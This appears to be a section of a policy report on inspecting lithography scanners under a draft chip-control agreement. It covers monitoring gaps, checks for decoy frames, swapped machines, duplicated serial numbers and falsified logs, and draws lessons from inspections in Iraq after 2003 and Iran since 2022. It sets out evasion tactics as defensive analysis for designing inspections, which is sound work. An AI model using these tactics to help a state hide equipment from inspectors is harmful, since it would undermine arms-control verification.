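A long L limits what a missing scanner can have done, but it isn't evidence that the scanner stayed where it was. After a 30-day gap, an inspectorate that trusts the low EUV estimate can conclude that no scanner removed during the gap has yet produced usable wafers elsewhere. A removed scanner could still be in a warehouse, with two months of work left before it can produce them.

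If inspectors find the scanner in its bay and a test shows that it is the original machine in working order, they can accept a much longer gap than if they had found the bay empty. To have produced wafers elsewhere during the gap, the scanner would have had to be moved and reassembled twice. On the low estimates, that takes nearly six months for an EUV scanner and nearly two months for an immersion scanner.

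A weak check gives no such protection. Suppose inspectors lose sight of an EUV scanner for 30 days in January, and the state removes it and leaves a decoy in the bay. In February, inspectors count the frames, find the correct number and investigate no further. After another 30-day gap in May, they again reason that 30 days is far less than 91. By then the scanner has been away for about five months and may have been exposing wafers for two.

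The arithmetic was right for each gap, but the time should have been measured from the last check that could have exposed a decoy. If the visits between several short gaps are too superficial to expose one, those gaps count as one long gap.

Continuity of knowledge avoids this problem. While it holds, inspectors know that the scanner has not moved, so an error in L does no harm, even if a move would take three days rather than three months. An inspectorate that relied on L alone would depend on an estimate that a single well-trained crew could prove wrong, and it might not discover the error until chips appeared.

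L also does not apply if the state leaves the scanner in place and uses the gap to make forbidden chips in its declared fab. A 30-day gap is too short to take a wafer through a two-month process, but the state could finish wafers it had started under another label, or hide half-made ones before the inspectors return.

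## Re-establishing knowledge after a gap

When inspectors get back into a fab, they have to find out whether the scanners in the bays are the same ones that were there before, and whether any were removed and brought back. They can learn very little of this from a quick count, and the more informative checks take days.

### What returning inspectors can check

The inspectors first walk through the hall and check the number of scanners against the register. An empty bay shows that a scanner is missing. Even if every bay is full, a scanner may be gone, because a retired machine or a hollow frame could have taken its place. During this first walk, the inspectors should also put a new seal between each scanner and its floor anchor. Otherwise the operator could finish rebuilding one machine while they test another.

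Inspectors then read the serial numbers on each frame and on its light source, projection optics and two stages, which makes 250 numbers in a fab with 50 scanners. If the numbers match the register, nobody has substituted a different machine or major module, provided that the numbers are hard to transfer. A metal serial plate is easy to unscrew and move, so inspectors should prefer a number engraved on a part the scanner can't work without. The random grain in a metal casting, photographed at the first inspection, would be harder still to fake.

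A scanner with all the right numbers may still have left and returned, so inspectors look at the parts a crew would have had to undo to move it. If an earlier inspector painted a line across each anchor bolt and the metal beside it, the line breaks when someone turns the bolt. Inspectors also check the pipe and cable joints. Engineers open some of these for ordinary repairs, so a few new gaskets mean little, but several hundred would mean that someone had disconnected the whole machine.

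The scanner's records can support this evidence. They should show when the vacuum pumps ran, how many pulses the laser fired and which corrections the engineers applied to the stages. Those corrections should drift slowly while the machine stays in place and jump after a move. An operator can edit the records, but would have to keep the pump, laser and stage data consistent with one another and with the history of every wafer the scanner supposedly exposed.

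The slowest check is the test exposure, which shows that no major module is missing or broken. The exposed wafer can also help identify the machine, because each scanner distorts its image slightly differently. Inspectors who kept a wafer from an earlier visit can compare the two patterns. They would have to ask the operator to switch off the scanner's corrections for both exposures, since the corrections are meant to remove these differences.

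The times in the table are rough estimates for a fab with 50 scanners.

| Check | Time | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Under an hour | An empty bay | A decoy or a different machine |
| Serial numbers of frame and modules | Two or three days for one team | Substitution, if the numbers are hard to transfer | Removal and return |
| Pedestal, connections and records | About a week for one team | Recent reinstallation by a hurried crew | Reinstallation by a crew that restored every mark |
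| Test exposure | Seven working days for one inspector | Missing or broken modules | A different machine that works equally well |

None of these checks can show how the operator used a scanner while it stood in its bay. The laser's pulse count might give the number of exposures, but not the patterns. Engineers could also have opened the optics, measured them and put them back, and a later test exposure would still look normal. To learn what the fab made, inspectors have to examine its masks, half-finished wafers and resist deliveries.

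### A 45-day gap at a fab with 50 scanners

Suppose a fab has 10 EUV scanners and 40 immersion scanners. The operator cuts power to the inspectors' cameras on 1 March and keeps the inspectors out until 15 April. When they return, all 50 machines are present and working.

None of the ten EUV scanners can have left as a complete machine during the gap and be working again by 15 April. On the low estimates, a crew needs three weeks to dismantle and remove a scanner, and another ten to rebuild and calibrate it. A scanner that went to a warehouse and came straight back would need 91 days, about twice the length of the gap. One that also printed wafers at a secret site would need two full relocations, or 182 days. The conclusion holds even if the low estimate is too high by a third.

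The same reasoning makes a swap very unlikely. After three weeks of removal, the crew would have had only 24 days to install a different EUV scanner, a job that takes ten weeks even by the low estimate. If the bay now holds a working EUV scanner, it is almost certainly the one that stood there before the gap. Serial numbers are still worth reading because the operator could have exchanged a single module.

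An immersion scanner, however, could have left and returned. The round trip takes about 28 days on the low estimate, which leaves up to 17 days for engineers to study the machine in a warehouse. Printing wafers elsewhere looks impossible, but only by a thin margin, because it would have required two relocations, or 56 days. A crew that could complete each move in 20 days would have had five days of production in between.

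The operator could also have replaced an immersion scanner with another of the same model. One crew could have removed the original in the first week of March, and a second could have spent the next three weeks installing a used machine from the state's storage. The original could be working at a secret site by 29 March, 17 days before the inspectors return. The replacement would pass both the count and the test exposure.

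A state with a spare scanner that nobody knows about usually seems to have little reason to swap it for the declared one, because it can install the spare at the secret site instead. A swap makes sense mainly when the spare is slow or badly worn. Inspectors should therefore test speed and overlay as well as line width, because a worn machine is more likely to fail on the first two.

| What might have happened in 45 days | EUV scanner | Immersion scanner |
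|---|---|---|
| It left and returned without printing elsewhere | Excluded, unless the crew took half the low estimate | Possible |
| It printed wafers elsewhere and returned | Excluded by a wide margin | Unlikely, but a very fast crew might manage it |
| A different machine now stands in the bay | Almost excluded | Possible until inspectors check the modules |
| Someone exchanged one module | Possible until inspectors check the modules | Possible until inspectors check the modules |
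| It printed forbidden chips without moving | Possible | Possible |

If the painted lines and old gaskets on all forty immersion scanners are intact, a round trip becomes much less likely too. But this evidence exists only if inspectors prepared it before the gap. The gap must also be counted from the last reliable check. If inspectors had no working cameras and last verified the immersion scanners 20 days before 1 March, the gap is 65 days rather than 45, which is long enough for two low-estimate relocations with nine days of production between them.

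The last row of the table probably matters most. Based on the figures in the opening example, the ten EUV scanners could have made enough exposures for about 65,000 finished wafers during the gap without leaving their bays. One relocated scanner working for 17 days would have made enough for about 2,400. Inspectors who checked only whether any machine had moved would have missed the larger risk.

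### Iraq after 2003

Iraq shows what can happen to tagged equipment when inspectors leave and cannot return. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that monitored Iraq's missile, chemical and biological sites, had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment, according to its spokesman Ewen Buchanan (RFE/RL, 2004). The IAEA had sealed and tagged machines that could be useful for nuclear weapons. Both withdrew their inspectors in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and then had to follow events mainly through commercial satellite images.

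UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) has the fullest figures. Inspectors had visited 411 sites in the months before the war, and analysts later obtained images of 378 of them. Monitored equipment or material was missing from 109 sites. All of it was gone from 52 sites and part of it from 44, while the other 13 were missing only items stored in the open. The 109 sites had held about 7,900 monitored items. Three months earlier, UNMOVIC's *Twentieth quarterly report* (2005) had put the number of stripped or razed sites at about 90, out of 353 with images.

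| Equipment | Removed | Recorded in Iraq | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making missile hardware | 289 | 340 | 85% |
| Equipment for making solid propellant | 94 | 132 | 71% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 53 | 98 | 54% |
| Fermenters, bioreactors and similar tanks | 37 | 405 | 9% |

UNMOVIC suggests that the biological sites lost less because they were smaller and probably had better local guards. The figures could understate the losses, since the images did not show equipment inside undamaged buildings. Some of the missing material may also have burned. UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004) describes a ruined chemical store at Al Qaa Qaa, a large weapons complex, where inspectors had made a full inventory in December 2002. Analysts could tell from the inventory that the store had held enough metal powder and other flammable chemicals to explain the damage.

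The IAEA found a similar pattern at nuclear-related sites. Its *Letter dated 11 April 2005 from the Director General* (2005) reports that it had reviewed images of 141 of 175 primary sites and found significant dismantling and removal at 37 of the most capable ones. An earlier letter (IAEA, 2004) describes the dismantling of entire buildings that had housed sealed milling machines, electron-beam welders and other precision equipment. In both cases the IAEA could see that buildings were gone but needed access on the ground to draw firm conclusions about what had happened to their contents.

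Investigators traced very little of this equipment. In early 2004, IAEA staff visited a scrapyard in Rotterdam because a shipment there contained traces of uranium ore. Their photographs also showed missile engines. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN: Iraqi Weapons Sites Looted*, UNMOVIC compared one engine's serial number with its database and found that it had monitored the engine in Iraq. More engines could have passed through the yard unnoticed.

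UNMOVIC later found other engines in Jordan. By the end of November 2004, the Jordanian and Dutch authorities had destroyed a total of 45 engines while UNMOVIC inspectors watched. The following March, UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, asked the Security Council what had happened to 326 engines of the same type, according to RFE/RL. It is unclear whether the 326 included the 45 that had been destroyed, but either way investigators had traced only about one engine in seven or eight.

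They did worse with the precision machines. The IAEA stated in its 2004 letter that it had found none of them, and that no country had reported importing or exporting any, although the Security Council required such reports. UNMOVIC asked Iraq's neighbours about missing equipment. Syria and Iran denied that any relevant scrap had passed through their territory, and Saudi Arabia had not replied by May 2005.

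Tags and seals did little to prevent removal once the inspectors had gone. HeraldNet reports that the scrapyards in Jordan held some equipment with UN tags and a large amount of untagged equipment "in very good condition". UN News' *Over 340 tons of high explosives missing from Iraq* (2004) reports that the missing explosives included 195 tonnes of HMX, a powerful military explosive, that had been under IAEA seal. Iraq told the agency in October 2004 that the explosives had disappeared during looting the year before. By contrast, in August 2004 IAEA inspectors verified about 550 tonnes of nuclear material at a storage site near Baghdad, where they had a known inventory, a single location and permission to enter.

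A reliable earlier check can also help date a loss. At Muthanna, Iraq's former chemical weapons centre, an American-led team reported that someone had breached all the sealed structures. It could not tell whether the government had removed equipment after 1998 or looters had taken it after March 2003. UNMOVIC could narrow the dates because its inspectors had found the seals intact in December 2002. But one bunker, full of damaged nerve-agent rockets, had been too dangerous for inspectors to inventory in the 1990s, so nobody could later establish whether anything was missing from it.

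Looters in Iraq did not have to hide what they were doing, and analysts noticed much of the removal because whole buildings disappeared. But a government that covertly moved one scanner would leave the fab building intact, so later images would look the same as earlier ones.

### Iran since 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the IAEA had cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and bellows. Rotors are the thin-walled tubes that spin uranium gas to enrich it, and bellows are flexible joints in some rotors. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. As a result, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and will not be able to restore it, according to IAEA (2025).

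Suppose inspectors knew of 5,000 centrifuges when the cameras were removed and later count 7,000. They know that the workshops made at least 2,000 more, but they can't tell whether another 1,000 are in a building they have never seen. Counting the 7,000 more carefully would not help, because any hidden machines are not among them.

Iran then became much harder to inspect. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants and other nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board. Weapons usually need enrichment of about 90 per cent. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to PBS. In its June report, the IAEA couldn't establish the status of Iran's centrifuges either, according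 to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but in November Iran was still refusing access to the sites bombed in 2025 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran argued that talks about inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also raised concerns about confidentiality and about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

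One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Declaring a scanner would likewise be of limited use if no inspector had examined it, because there would be no module numbers or test wafer for later comparison.

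By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for 17 months, far beyond its one-month goal for the most dangerous material. The time it takes to relocate a scanner would give little protection over a gap that long. A state that began dismantling an EUV scanner on the first day could have it working after 91 days and run it for the remaining 14 months. At the rate in the opening example, that is enough time for about 61,000 finished wafers.

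### Why scanners are easier to recount than centrifuges

A state that doesn't build scanners can increase its stock during a gap only by importing them. Scanners are large, only a handful of firms make them, and each scanner's serial number is in its maker's records. Centrifuge parts are harder to track because they are small, a workshop can make them in large numbers, and no foreign manufacturer has an independent record of a rotor's serial number.

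Inspectors can therefore calculate how many scanners they should find. They take the number at the last reliable check, add the maker's deliveries since then, and subtract exports and any machines they saw destroyed. If a country had 60 EUV scanners before a gap and received four during it, it should have 64. If inspectors count only 63, they can ask about the missing machine by its serial number. They cannot do this calculation for Iran's centrifuges because they do not know how many have been made since 2022.

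Even after a long gap, inspectors should be able to recount every EUV scanner, since ten teams could do it in about 12 days if governments let them in. Immersion scanners would take longer. Nobody has published a reliable world total, but suppose there are 1,500 in 150 fabs and a team needs four days at each fab. Ten teams would take 60 days, long enough for an operator to move a machine from a fab they had counted to one they had not. The inspectors could prevent this by using at least 22 teams, which would finish in under 28 days, or by sealing each scanner as they counted it. They could also detect a machine counted twice by matching module numbers.

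A recount can show that a scanner is missing without showing where it went. In Iraq, inspectors used their databases to establish what had been at each site and to identify an engine that turned up in Rotterdam, but the databases did not help them find the other engines. Searching for scanners is easier in one respect. A scanner sold for scrap is no longer a threat, and a working one needs a suitable building, parts and skilled engineers, all of which investigators can look for.

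### When a state builds its own scanners

These advantages weaken once a state builds its own machines. China is the obvious case, with reported plans for about 20 domestic immersion scanners in 2027. If inspectors lose access to the factory that assembles the scanners, they no longer know how many should exist. The IAEA has had this problem with Iranian centrifuges since 2022.

The numbers are much smaller for scanners than for centrifuges, though. A factory that makes 20 scanners a year could produce two or three during a 45-day gap and about 28 in 17 months. A workshop that made ten centrifuges a day could produce more than 5,000 in those 17 months. If inspectors know the scanner factory's maximum output, they can calculate the maximum number of unregistered machines. But even two immersion scanners could support production far above the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold, so knowing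 that maximum offers limited reassurance.

The ceiling also holds only if there is no second factory. Baker notes that an older IAEA inspection system, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A secret scanner factory would be harder to supply than a centrifuge workshop, because it would need lenses or mirrors, stages and light sources of unusual quality. Inspectors could therefore count the projection optics where a domestic supplier makes them, as well as the finished scanners. If the supplier had delivered 12 sets of optics and the declared factory had used only 10, inspectors would have to find the other two.

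Serial numbers are also less trustworthy when the scanner's maker is domestic. ASML's records are useful for checking China's declarations partly because China does not control them. A state-owned toolmaker could build two scanners with the same serial number, declare one and hide the other. Inspectors who visited the declared machine would find every number correct, and a test exposure would confirm that it worked. To detect the duplicate, they would have to monitor the toolmaker's factory or find the second machine.

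The inspectorate should put its own marks on domestic scanners before they leave the factory, and take a reference wafer from each. It should also watch the factory continuously, even if occasional visits are enough for fabs that use only imported EUV machines. After a gap in that watch, inspectors can still recount the marked scanners. Any unmarked scanners built during the gap would remain unknown until someone found them or inferred their existence from the factory's records and supplies.
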